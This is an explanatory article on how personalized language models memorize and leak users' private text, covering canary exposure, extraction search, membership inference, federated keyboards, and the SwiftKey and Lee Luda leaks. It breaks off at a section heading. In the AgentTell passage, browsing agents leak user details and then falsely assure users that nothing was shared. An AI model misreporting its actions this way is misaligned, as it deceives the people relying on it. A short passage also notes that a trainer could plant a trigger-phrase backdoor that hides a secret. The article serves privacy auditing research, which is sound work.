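# How personalized language models memorize and leak their users' private text

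## Where does a user's text end up in a personalized system?

A personalized language model is a program that predicts text and adapts to the people who use it. Phone keyboards suggest a friend's surname after the first name, email programs finish a sentence in the sender's usual style, and AI assistants bring up something from last month's conversation. All of them need the user's own writing to do this, and that writing can include addresses, diagnoses and passwords. Privacy researchers study whether a model retains such text and whether somebody can recover it. They call the retention unintended memorization when the text doesn't help with the model's task, and they call the recovery extraction.

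### How a model takes in text

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. After "see you", a keyboard's model might give "tomorrow" a probability of 0.2 and "aardvark" almost zero, and the keyboard displays the top few candidates. An assistant such as ChatGPT picks a token, adds it to the text, and predicts again until the reply is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole passage.

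These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into a prediction. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage et al., 2023) mentions language models of about three million weights for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, while the models behind assistants have billions. Training sets the weights. The training program runs the model on a stretch of text, looks up the probability p that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce −log p, which raises p. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a narrower body of text, such as one company's or one person's email.

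An adapter lets an operator fine-tune a model for each user without storing a full copy per person. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Small Is Enough* (2026), which presents a system for rewriting AI-edited text in the user's own style, gives the standard formula, W′ = W + (α/r)BA. W is one of the model's large grids of weights and stays frozen. A and B are thin grids that training adjusts, r is their narrow dimension (the rank), and α sets how strongly they count. A 1,000-by-1,000 W holds a million numbers, while A and B at rank 4 hold 8,000 between them. The paper's system stores only A and B for each user.

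Training can also happen on users' phones, through a method called federated learning. In each round, as Zhang and colleagues describe it for Gboard, the server picks hundreds or thousands of available phones. Each phone downloads the current model, trains it briefly on the text stored there, and sends back the resulting change in the weights, called the model update. The server averages these updates into a new version of the model, which the next round starts from. After enough rounds, Google compresses and tests the model and ships it to Gboard's users. The messages stay on the phones, but the changes they made to the weights go to the server.

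### One card number in three places

Suppose that a woman, Ruth, texts her brother "my card number is" and then sixteen digits.

Ruth's message may be used to train a shared model, which learns from many users' text and serves all of them. Each training step on the message raises the probability of her card digits after the words that precede them. A model that never trained on the message would give each digit a probability of about 1 in 10 and the whole number about 1 in 10^16, though somewhat higher in practice because a card's first digits identify the issuer and the last is a checksum. If training raises the probability enough, a stranger who types "my card number is" may see Ruth's digits in the suggestion bar. Researchers measure this effect in bits, using a metric called exposure. Nobody can find the number in the weights and delete it, because no single weight holds it. Federated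 learning doesn't change this, because it moves the training onto the phones but still produces a shared model.

A personal model, or a small add-on to one, trains on one person's text. Ruth's number makes up a far larger share of that text than it would of a whole country's typing, and training focuses on her words. The rewriting system in *Small Is Enough*, for example, computes its loss only over the tokens the user wrote, not the machine-written tokens that accompany them. However, Ruth is normally the only person who uses the result.

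It is less clear how much a user gains from having her own weights. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares shared and per-user adapters on Gemma, Google's family of small open models. With the one-billion-weight version and rank-4 adapters, one adapter shared by all users averaged 33.06 across users. Adapters fine-tuned on each user averaged 33.27 and beat the shared one for 60% of users. Adapters that a second network generated for each user averaged 34.08 and beat the shared one for 77%. These margins are modest, and some designers would rather store less per person. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) proposes LINEUP, which replaces each user's private adapter with a code of eight numbers and relies on shared components for the rest. This reduces the personal state an operator has to guard, though user histories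 still need access controls, according to the paper's ethics statement.

The third place is stored memory, text about a user that an assistant saves and puts back into the model's input in later conversations. Say Ruth asks an assistant to tidy up the message to her brother, and the software saves a note containing the card number. A week later she asks about train times, and the software pastes her saved notes above the question. The model's weights have not changed. The number is stored in a database as ordinary text, so the model can copy it digit for digit, and the operator can remove it by deleting that line and any backups.

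Small models gain little from having a user's text in their input. In the Gemma comparison, the untuned one-billion-weight model averaged 23.34 with a user's examples and 23.12 without them, about ten points below any version with an adapter. This is one reason to expect systems small enough for a phone to personalize through their weights and large assistants to personalize through memory.

The same text can end up in all three places. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed the providers' policies and found that by September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both trained on consumer chats unless the user opted out. A number that Ruth typed once could then end up in a saved transcript, in the assistant's memory and, after the next training run, in the weights of a model that serves millions of other people.

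### Who might receive it

Another user could get Ruth's number without trying, because a keyboard offers suggestions automatically. Mireshghallah and Li allow for this in their table of privacy incidents, which lists innocent users and bystanders as well as malicious ones among the people who may see leaked data.

The company that operates the service can usually access users' text without a leak, though how much it can see depends on the design. For Gboard, Zhang and colleagues state that Google's federated learning service neither logs individual updates nor grants anyone access to them, while engineers with permission can open the model after each round. An assistant's operator holds the conversation itself, and other people can obtain it through the operator. According to Mireshghallah and Li, Google kept Gemini conversations that human reviewers had read, even after users deleted them,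 and a federal court order of May 2025 required OpenAI to preserve chats that its users had deleted. Mireshghallah and Li's table lists the model's role in incidents of this type as "not directly involved".

An assistant that acts for Ruth may also pass her information to a third party, such as a shop, a colleague or a website, even without writing it down anywhere. *AgentTell* (2026) tested AI agents that browse the web for a user and recorded what the visited sites could infer from their behaviour. In one scenario, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude opened the help guide for Premium subscribers, which revealed the user's plan in the site's access log. The agent then told the user that it had not shared the plan name. Agents gave such false assurances in 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions that leaked something, and this happened with all six underlying models. Personal attributes and account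 settings were among the facts that leaked most, while the names of services where the user had accounts leaked least.

An attacker who wants a user's card number and can only query the model types "my card number is" in many variations and watches what comes back. An attacker with a copy of the model can do the same without limit, with no operator to notice, and can read exact probabilities where the keyboard displays only three words. A keyboard model is not hard to copy, since every phone has one. Zhang and colleagues note that many more parties can reach a model after its public release than before. They therefore reserve their strongest protection for released models. This protection is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's text can change what training produces.

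Most of the technical literature concerns a few of these routes. In a position paper arguing for a change in that balance, Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or cryptographic protection for chats. But two of the best-known leaks from personalized text systems suggest that a shared model's weights are not the only source of danger.

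### SwiftKey, 2016

In late July 2016, users of SwiftKey, a phone keyboard that Microsoft had bought earlier that year, began to see other people's email addresses and phone numbers in the suggestion bar. The Register's *No need to panic, says SwiftKey* quotes one user who had only the UK English pack installed but was getting a stranger's German predictions. Another user heard from a woman whose brand-new phone was suggesting both his or her private and work email addresses. Without any technical tools, the woman then extracted suggestions by going through the alphabet letter by letter, and passed on the words. Cara McGoogan reported this in a Telegraph story that *SwiftKey Keyboard Leaked User Information to Strangers* (2016) reproduces in part.

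SwiftKey kept a copy of what each keyboard had learned in the cloud, so that a user could carry it to a new phone. After some users saw other people's data, the company switched off this sync service and removed email addresses from its predictions. In its public statement, it acknowledged "unfamiliar terms" and, rarely, emails, but denied any security issue and gave no cause. TNW and Griffin (2016), in *SwiftKey security scare after people using smart keyboard see other people's data*, both report that the company blamed a syncing bug. When an update restored the service the next month, Android Authority's *SwiftKey update fixes privacy-threatening account error* described keyboards that had synced with the wrong accounts.

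The symptoms fit that explanation well. A complete set of German predictions on an English keyboard looks like one other person's profile sent to the wrong phone, whereas a shared model that had memorized scraps of many people's typing would produce odd fragments in the user's own language. The profile clearly held usable text too, since Microsoft's help page for the keyboard, *What do I do if I've lost my learned language data?*, advises users who have logged back in to start typing an email address and see whether the prediction returns. In terms of Ruth's example, the number was in a personal model, where it did no harm until the sync service sent that model to someone else.

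### Lee Luda, 2020–2021

Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda), a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It drew more than 750,000 users in about three weeks. Scatter Lab had built it from private conversations on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, which people had submitted to two of the company's other apps, Text At and Science of Love. Science of Love analysed couples' chats and gave dating advice. Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that by 10 January users were protesting that real names, bank account numbers and account holders from their chats had been exposed. Scatter Lab suspended the bot two days later, amid a separate outcry over its remarks about minorities.

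The chatbot Lee Luda answered users with sentences that real women had typed to other people. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021), Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* and Park's Korean law journal article, *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (2021), all give the same summary of the decision by the Korean regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. The developer, Scatter Lab, used people's chats in two ways. It trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 people, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. Separately, it put about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties into a response database, and the bot selected its replies from there rather than generating them. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot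 Use* (2026) comes close to classifying the case as memorization, because it describes how language models can reproduce sensitive training data and then gives Lee Luda as the first of its "well-documented incidents".

Scatter Lab gave the same account of the mechanism. Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reports that in January 2021 the company promised to discard both a database of separate sentences and a trained conversation model. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told Kim Jung-min and Sarah Chea (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that the next version would say only sentences absent from the database. What the chatbot disclosed is disputed. Kim Jong-youn maintained that the company had stripped letters and numbers from the database beforehand, and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics".

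The Commission also found a leak that didn't involve a chatbot. Between October 2019 and January 2021, Scatter Lab posted AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences on GitHub, a public code-sharing site where anyone could download them. The sentences contained 22 first names and 34 place names, as specific as a district or neighbourhood, and showed whether the people talking were friends or lovers.

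In April 2021 the Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of the privacy law, the first such sanction against an AI company in South Korea. Scatter Lab had relied on a line about "new service development" in the two apps' privacy policies, which users accepted by logging in. The Commission did not accept that users had consented to a service that could show their conversations to other people (Park). The company had also kept the data of members who had left, according to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. In the civil suit that followed, the Seoul Eastern District Court rejected the company's argument that it had pseudonymized the chats sufficiently and awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person on 12 June 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*). Scatter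 Lab had appealed by mid-July (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

The company had made a bolder claim about the trained model. Koo quotes its position that the model had learned only patterns of conversation and stored data as vector values, so there was "absolutely no risk" of a leak. The finding about the response database doesn't show whether this is true. Every language model stores what it learns in training as numbers, and whether a person's text can be recovered from them has to be measured.

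## How do researchers measure whether a model has memorized a secret?

The probability a model gives to a user's sentence depends on how ordinary the sentence is as well as on whether the model memorized it. A decent English model rates "Mary had a little lamb" as more likely than "correct horse battery staple" even if only the second phrase appeared in its training data. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu, et al., 2018) avoids this problem by planting a random number, called a canary, in the training data. Nothing else in the data helps the model predict that number, so if the model rates it as more likely than other numbers, the difference must come from the planted copy.

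### Planting and ranking a canary

The tester chooses a format with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by blanks for nine digits. The set of candidates, R, contains every way to fill the blanks, which here means all 10^9 nine-digit strings. The tester draws one at random (281265017 in the paper's example), adds the completed sentence to the training data once or many times, and trains the model exactly as the operator would train the real one.

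Next comes the scoring. The log-perplexity of a text is the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions:

Px(x₁…xₙ) = −log₂ Pr(x₁…xₙ) = Σ −log₂ Pr(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

Each token adds to the score the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which training reduces. A digit with a probability of 1 in 10 adds 3.3 bits, so nine unpredictable digits add about 29.9. In the example, the canary scored 14.63. The runner-up, 281265117, differs from it by one digit and scored 18.56, which makes it about 15 times less likely.

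A canary's rank is the number of candidates with a log-perplexity no higher than its own, counting itself. Exposure converts the rank into bits:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂ rank

| Rank among 10^9 candidates | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 (the most likely) | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 (the median) | 1 |
| 1,000,000,000 (the least likely) | 0 |

The exposure formula compares how many guesses it takes to find the canary with and without the model. Without the model, a person needs about |R|/2 guesses on average. With it, they can try the candidates from most to least likely, which takes as many guesses as the canary's rank. Exposure is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the first number to the second, plus one bit that Carlini and colleagues added to simplify the formula.

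An unmemorized canary can also score well by chance. It is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so one in eight scores 3 bits or more and about one in a thousand scores 10 or more. The average is 1.44, according to *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026). Scores from different formats aren't comparable, because the maximum score depends on the number of candidates. For example, a four-digit code can score at most 13.3 bits.

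### Estimating the rank

Scoring every candidate soon becomes impractical. Carlini and colleagues estimate that scoring every 16-digit card number would take 4,100 years on a single graphics processor. They offer two shortcuts, both based on the fact that exposure equals −log₂ of the fraction of candidates at least as likely as the canary.

The simple shortcut is to score a random sample of candidates and use the fraction that score better than the canary. This works for weakly memorized canaries. But if the canary ranks near the top, even a million samples will probably include none that score better, and the tester learns only that the exposure is above about 20.

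For those cases, the tester fits a curve to the sampled scores. The paper uses a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with one tail longer than the other. The area under the curve to the left of the canary's log-perplexity estimates the fraction of candidates with a lower log-perplexity, and −log₂ of that area estimates the exposure. The curve matched the measured scores closely, and a statistical test on a million samples found no significant difference. This is only partly reassuring because the estimate for a strongly memorized canary depends on the part of the curve that holds one candidate in a billion, and a million samples provide little evidence about that part.

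An estimate made this way has no upper limit, so it can reach 38 bits for a nine-digit number even though the true maximum is 29.9 bits. Carlini and colleagues consider this useful because it distinguishes a canary that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead.

### Getting the secret out

A canary can rank first without appearing on a user's screen. In the example, the canary starts with 2, but the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so someone who accepted the top suggestion at every step would end up with a different number. Carlini and colleagues therefore wrote a search program to test whether high exposure means that an attacker could recover the text.

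The program treats all possible completions as a tree that starts from the empty string and adds one digit at each branch. The length of a branch is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to that digit given the digits before it, so the distance from the root to a complete number is the number's log-perplexity. The most likely number therefore has the shortest path, which the program finds with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. It keeps a queue of strings ordered by path length, repeatedly extends the first one, and stops when the first one is a complete number.

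Suppose the secret is the two-digit number 74. The model gives 3 a probability of 0.5 as the first digit (1 bit), 7 a probability of 0.25 (2 bits), and each of the other eight digits 1/32 (5 bits). The program extends 3 first. If every digit after 3 is equally likely, each resulting number has a total of 4.3 bits. The program then extends 7. The model gives 4 a probability of 0.8 after 7, so 74 has a total of 2.3 bits. This is now the shortest path in the queue, and the search ends. Paths never get shorter as they grow, so the program can ignore the eight digits at 5 bits. It finds the most likely of the 100 possible numbers with three queries to the model.

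When the model had fully memorized a nine-digit canary, the search took about 10^5 queries, compared with 10^9 for brute force. The search gets faster as exposure rises, because the gap in likelihood between the memorized number and other candidates widens.

Carlini and colleagues then trained many models to the same accuracy, varying the training method and the number of times the canary appeared, and ran the search on each. It always recovered the canary when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. The true maximum for these canaries was about 30 bits, reached when the canary ranks first among the candidates. The search therefore starts to succeed roughly where one would expect, since it looks for the likeliest candidate. An attacker who can check guesses, for instance by trying card numbers at an online shop, can succeed even if the secret doesn't rank first.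 An exposure of 20 leaves that attacker about a thousand numbers to try.

### What happened in a very small model

Most of the paper's evidence about how memorization arises comes from a model with about 600,000 weights, a fifth the size of Google's keyboard models. It was an LSTM, an older type of network than those behind today's assistants, and it predicted text one character at a time. Its training data was the Penn Treebank, 5 MB of financial news.

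Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to a training set of news text and trained a model until its loss on held-out text stopped falling. When they prompted the model with the sentence up to "078-", it produced the remaining digits just by choosing the most likely next character each time. In repeated runs, two to four digits were enough for the model to complete the number.

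In another experiment, they placed a nine-digit canary near the start of the training data and measured its exposure after every batch. Exposure jumped each time the model trained on the batch containing the canary and drifted between those jumps, sometimes downwards. After one full pass through the data, exposure was 3 bits. One canary in eight would reach that level by chance, but the timing of the jumps links the rise to training on the canary. After three passes, exposure was 8 bits.

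The canary's exposure peaked before the model began overtraining, the stage at which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new text. Engineers often attribute memorization to overtraining. On a 5% sample of the news, however, exposure was highest at the tenth pass, when the loss on unseen text was lowest. By the fortieth pass the exposure estimate was slightly lower, although the canary ranked first throughout. Stopping training when the loss on unseen text was lowest, as good practice recommends, would therefore have produced the model with the highest measured exposure.

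The usual remedies for overtraining did not prevent memorization either. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced overtraining but left exposure unchanged. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no statistically significant difference at the settings that preserved accuracy. At full precision, the weights took up 2.4 MB, more than the 1.7 MB of the compressed news text, so the model could in principle have stored all of the text. The team therefore tried rounding each weight from 32 bits to 8. This cut the weights to about 0.6 MB and raised the loss only from 1.18 to 1.19, but the search still extracted the canary. Only differentially private training removed the effect, and it somewhat reduced accuracy.

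Training settings chosen for other reasons affected memorization considerably. For one size of model, exposure was 9.0 when training processed 16 examples at a time and 32.5 when it processed 128, with similar loss on unseen text. Memorization wasn't limited to one small news corpus, since a translation model trained on 100,000 English–Vietnamese sentence pairs also fully memorized a canary that appeared four times.

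Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their attack differs from a real one. It needs the model's exact probabilities and the words around the secret, while most services return only the chosen text. It also ignores the model's weights, which might reveal more. A low exposure therefore rules out only one way of attacking, with one prompt. Random digits in a newspaper corpus are also deliberately unusual text, so they are a better guide to how much a model memorizes in the worst case than for an ordinary message. The paper recommends more typical canaries for estimating average memorization.

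### Extraction by prompt length, and membership inference

Exposure needs a list of alternatives, and real training text doesn't come with one. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a measure that works on any passage. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the k tokens that preceded it in the training data, choosing the most likely token each time. They tested 50-token strings on a public model with six billion weights, which reproduced 33% of them with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. The sample deliberately over-represented passages that occur many times, so these percentages don't apply to the whole dataset. The model had memorized at least 1% of that.

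Testing what text a model actually outputs is closer to what people worry about, but the result depends on the tester having the right prompt. A passage that doesn't appear with a 50-token prompt may appear with a 450-token one. A single attempt also understates the risk, because assistants usually pick tokens with some randomness and an attacker can ask again.

In membership inference, the attacker has an easier task, which is to determine whether the model trained on a text they already have. In the strongest versions, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did this with more than 4,000 models of up to a billion weights. Under normal training conditions, the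 attack's score stayed below 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

They then took the 1,000 texts that the attack had marked most confidently as training data, of which 713 really were. Extracting even the easiest of those would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model's response to a text can therefore reveal that the text was in the training data even when extracting it is impractical.

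Extraction and membership inference can also give different results. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned models on medical sentences in four languages. Italian had the most extractable text, while membership inference worked best on English. However, they ran the two attacks on different kinds of model, and each language had its own starting model, so these rankings are weak evidence about the effect of language.

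Exposure predicts extraction imperfectly when testers apply it loosely. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models with one to two billion weights. They repeated each item between 1 and 50 times, then prompted the models with the text that came before it. LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 16.4% of the items that appeared five times and 94.7% of those that appeared twenty times. Gemma-3-1B reproduced only 7.7% of the items that appeared twenty times. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, exposure scored 0.689 at predicting which individual items the models would reproduce, compared with 0.544 for a recent membership score.

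The two papers ranked secrets against different things, so the clean switch between 31 and 33 bits may not conflict with this result. Carlini and colleagues compared the canary with every value that could have filled the same blank. Noor and colleagues compared each address or number with others from records they had left out of training. Some addresses are easier to predict than others whether or not a model has seen them, and the second kind of ranking doesn't correct for that, which probably explains part of the difference between the results. Noor and colleagues' extraction test also took the most likely token at each step instead of searching for the most likely whole string.

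Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that a secret's score on the usual loss-based measures doesn't determine whether it can be extracted, or vice versa. These scores depend only on the model's predictions along the secret's own text, so a dishonest trainer could teach a model to output the secret after an unrelated trigger phrase without making the scores look unusual. This requires control of the training, so it matters more for an outside inspector than for a company testing its own model in good faith.

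### How auditors use canaries now

Measuring exposure has become routine. Google used it to test Smart Compose, its email-completion model. TensorFlow Privacy, a public library of privacy tools, also includes it. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 examines how much the result depends on the auditor's choices.

One such choice is whether the secret appears in the model's input during training. In the OpenAI paper *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to produce replies containing a four-digit code. In some runs the input also contained the code, and in others it had "[redacted]" in its place. When they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on bank customers' queries with the code redacted, median exposure reached the 13.3-bit ceiling after the code had appeared 16 times. With the code visible in the input, median exposure was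 still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances. The model had learned to copy the code from the input, so it did not need to associate the code with the customer. When the testers put a new code in the input, the model copied the new one.

When a personalized assistant tidies up Ruth's message to her brother, her card number is in both the draft and the result. This evidence suggests that fine-tuning on such pairs would leave much less of a trace of the number than training a keyboard model to predict her messages from scratch. The OpenAI team warns against treating the low figure as a guarantee, because exposure rose when the input contained the code in a scrambled form.

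Timing also made a large difference. With a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), canaries that appeared eight times in the first fifth of training ended with a median exposure of 3.68, and those in the last fifth reached the ceiling. When the learning rate shrank during training, as it often does in practice, the order reversed, and the median was 8.76 for early canaries and 1.32 for late ones. Exposure also depended on how often other canaries appeared. Codes that appeared four times scored 3.36 when all the canaries were equally rare and reached the ceiling when some of the others appeared more often. Schwarzschild and colleagues advise auditors to test with the secret visible, hidden and replaced, and to try several plausible timings. They do not consider a low result under one protocol sufficient evidence of low risk under another.

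The choice of canary also affects how much leakage an audit detects. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) at Google Research fine-tuned adapters for a 12-billion-weight Gemma model on company emails. Strings of random tokens, the most obvious choice, gave a weak signal unless they appeared 30 times, seemingly because a small adapter struggles to learn text so unlike language. Emails written by the model itself, on a setting that makes its word choices less predictable, gave a much stronger signal. An auditor who used only random strings could have passed a model that leaks. Mitchell and colleagues call low measured leakage a necessary but often insufficient condition for privacy.

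Testers also plant canaries much more densely than secrets occur in real data. With ten copies of each, Mitchell and colleagues' canaries made up 6.4% of the training set. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) used 0.25%, chosen because it was enough for the model to memorize the canary. Such proportions are fine for comparing two ways of training, but they are little help in estimating the odds that a model memorizes a card number somebody typed once. The choice of score adds uncertainty too. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) finds that false alarms and misses can change materially depending on whether the tester uses the loss on the first few tokens, the loss on the whole string or exact recall. Anyone who prepares the data can also filter out canaries that look out of place, a weakness that *Quantifying Memorization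 and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) examines for models trained on DNA.

Research on location data raises the strongest objection to using exposure for private messages. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) studied models that predict where a person will go next. They argue that exposure assumes secrets are rare oddities with no value for the model's task, whereas a person's daily route is both what the model must learn and what should stay private. They compared each route with plausible routes of other people who move in similar ways, and found strong signs of memorization for up to 85% of the training routes in some settings. Their scores did not correlate with canary exposure for the same kind of model, but routes with higher scores were easier to extract.

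Much of what people type, including messages about a divorce or a diagnosis, consists of common words in a normal order, and a keyboard improves by learning to predict such sentences. Canaries measure unintended memorization well, but they were not designed to measure how much a model reveals about a person through the ordinary sentences it was meant to learn.

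## Do keyboard and email-completion models memorize what people type?

Few measurements of memorization exist for widely used models trained on real private messages. In the best-known one, Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Gmail's sentence-completion feature. This was the largest test in their study.

### The Smart Compose audit

The canaries were strings of five or seven random words. The first two and last two words were treated as known, so an attacker would only have to find the one or three words in the middle. The team planted each canary between 1 and 10,000 times and trained the full model on a billion word sequences.

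A canary that appeared once in the billion had negligible exposure. Exposure rose with the number of copies and reached about 10 bits at 10,000 copies, meaning the canary was about 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative. Even then, the team's search program did not come close to finding it.

How safe 10 bits is depends on how many words are missing. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives the English model's vocabulary as 50,000 words. With that vocabulary, 10 bits leaves an attacker about 50 candidates if one word is missing and more than 100 billion if three are.

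Carlini and colleagues attribute the low scores to the amount of training data. Their small news model trained on its canary again on every pass through the text, whereas a model that trains on a billion sequences makes few passes, so it sees each canary fewer times and memorizes it less. Google's model also had more text to fit per weight. Its English training data came to about 8 billion messages, while the comparable networks that Chen and colleagues tested had roughly 80 to 170 million weights.

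This is reassuring for someone who types a secret once, but less so for text that one account sends repeatedly, since an automated mailer can easily produce 10,000 copies of a sentence. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat the result as a guide for limiting how often unique text may appear and how much any small group of users may contribute.

### Which part of Smart Compose could leak, and to whom

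According to Chen and colleagues, Google also cleaned the text before training by replacing rare words, personal names, phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses with placeholders. Ruth's card number, typed as sixteen digits without spaces, would almost certainly have counted as a rare word. A sentence about her brother's chemotherapy would have stayed in the training text with only his name replaced, because the other words are common.

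Smart Compose then blended two models. The shared neural network learned from everyone's mail. Beside it, each user had a small n-gram model, which is in essence a table of how often short runs of words follow one another. Google built this table from the user's own sent mail of the past few months and rebuilt it periodically. At each step the system combined the two probabilities:

P = α · P_personal + (1 − α) · P_shared

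In offline tests, the best value of α was 0.4. Chen and colleagues give the example of a tester who types "Will this work for sm". The shared model alone completes this as "small group?", while the blend suggests "smartcompose?", a word from the tester's own mail. After the personal models launched, the click rate on suggestions rose by about 6% in relative terms.

Any Gmail user could see text that the shared network memorized, but text in Ruth's personal table could appear only in her own account, for instance to a colleague who writes email on her behalf. The exception would be an error like SwiftKey's that sent the table to somebody else. Chen and colleagues state that Google did extensive testing, based on the canary method, to ensure that the model memorized only common phrases used by several people. That assurance can only apply to the shared network, because the personal table is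 meant to repeat phrases that one person uses.

### Keyboards trained across many phones

Google trains the models in its keyboard, Gboard, by federated learning. *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning* (Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this affects what the finished model memorizes. The experiment simulated federated training on public posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, using a network of 1.3 million weights modelled on Gboard's. About 392,000 simulated phones each held roughly 2,000 words of these posts.

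Researchers planted 90 canaries, each a string of five random words, and varied how many phones held a canary and how much of each phone's text it replaced. The rarest canary appeared 13 times and the most common about 24,500 times. One test counted a canary as memorized if the model rated it more likely than two million random strings. A harder test gave the model the canary's first word and counted a success if a search for the most likely continuation returned the other four.

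| Training method | Canaries ranked first (of 90) | Canaries recovered from the first word |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled text, ordinary training | 52–54 | 42–45 |
| Shuffled text, federated averaging | 65–69 | 56–58 |
| Text grouped by user, ordinary training | 37–51 | 19–39 |
| Text grouped by user, federated averaging | 19–26 | 0–2 |
| The same, with a cap on each phone's update | 11 | 0 |

The ranges cover different batch sizes, which made no consistent difference. All of these models predicted the next word with roughly 24% accuracy.

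Averaging updates from thousands of phones increased memorization on shuffled text but reduced it when each user's text stayed together, as it does on real phones. The likely reason is that the model trains on a given secret less often when text is grouped by user. If eight people each type the same phrase 25 times, shuffling spreads those 200 copies throughout training. In federated training with 5,000 phones per round, one of the eight takes part in about one round in ten, and its update is averaged with 4,999 others that have nothing to do with the phrase. The results fit this explanation. In federated training, no canary with about 200 copies on eight phones ranked first, but at least one with the same number of copies spread over about 80 phones did.

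Before averaging the phones' updates, the software shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, which limits how much a phone with 200 copies of one phrase can change the weights. In the simulation, this cut the number of top-ranked canaries from 26 to 11. With random noise added as well, which a formal privacy guarantee requires, the number was 12. The noise helped more on shuffled text, where there was more memorization left to remove.

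The simulated phones all held the same amount of text, unlike real people's phones. Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) ran the test on real phones in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*. They trained a next-word model on Spanish-language Gboard users with capped updates and added noise, combining updates from 20,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds. They added 189 artificial phones carrying 27 canaries, such as "extranjera conciertos mercadeo cucharadas segundos". Each artificial phone held 200 sentences, of which 1, 14 or all 200 were copies of its canary. They used three canaries for each combination of phones per canary and copies per phone, and the table gives the canaries' approximate ranks among two million random strings.

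| Phones sharing the canary | 1 copy per phone | 14 copies per phone | 200 copies per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 637,000; 1.55 million; 1.6 million | 1,600; 41,000; 542,000 | 270,000; 347,000; 894,000 |
| 4 | 281,000; 308,000; 1.37 million | 1; 16; 762 | 263; 904; 4,900 |
| 16 | 3,700; 112,000; 129,000 | 1; 1; 1 | 1; 1; 1 |

A search that started from a canary's first two words recovered all six canaries that 16 phones had typed repeatedly, one that four phones had shared, and none that belonged to a single phone. The test made memorization more likely than normal use would, since each artificial phone took part about 1,150 times, ten to a hundred times as often as a real one.

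Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the single-phone canaries as far from memorized, and nobody could have extracted them this way. But one of the nine ranked about 1,600th of two million. If the model had retained nothing, the chance of any of them ranking that high would be below 1%, so it probably retained a faint trace of one phone's text. The team ran the experiment only once because each run takes three weeks on users' phones. They made no formal privacy claim because the server cannot verify how many phones are available or that it samples them at random.

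The 16-phone canaries show a limit that tuning cannot remove. According to the paper, a keyboard that didn't learn phrases shared by small groups would work poorly for speakers of a minority dialect. But the same process can also teach it a door code that sixteen neighbours keep texting to visitors.

### Accepting every suggestion

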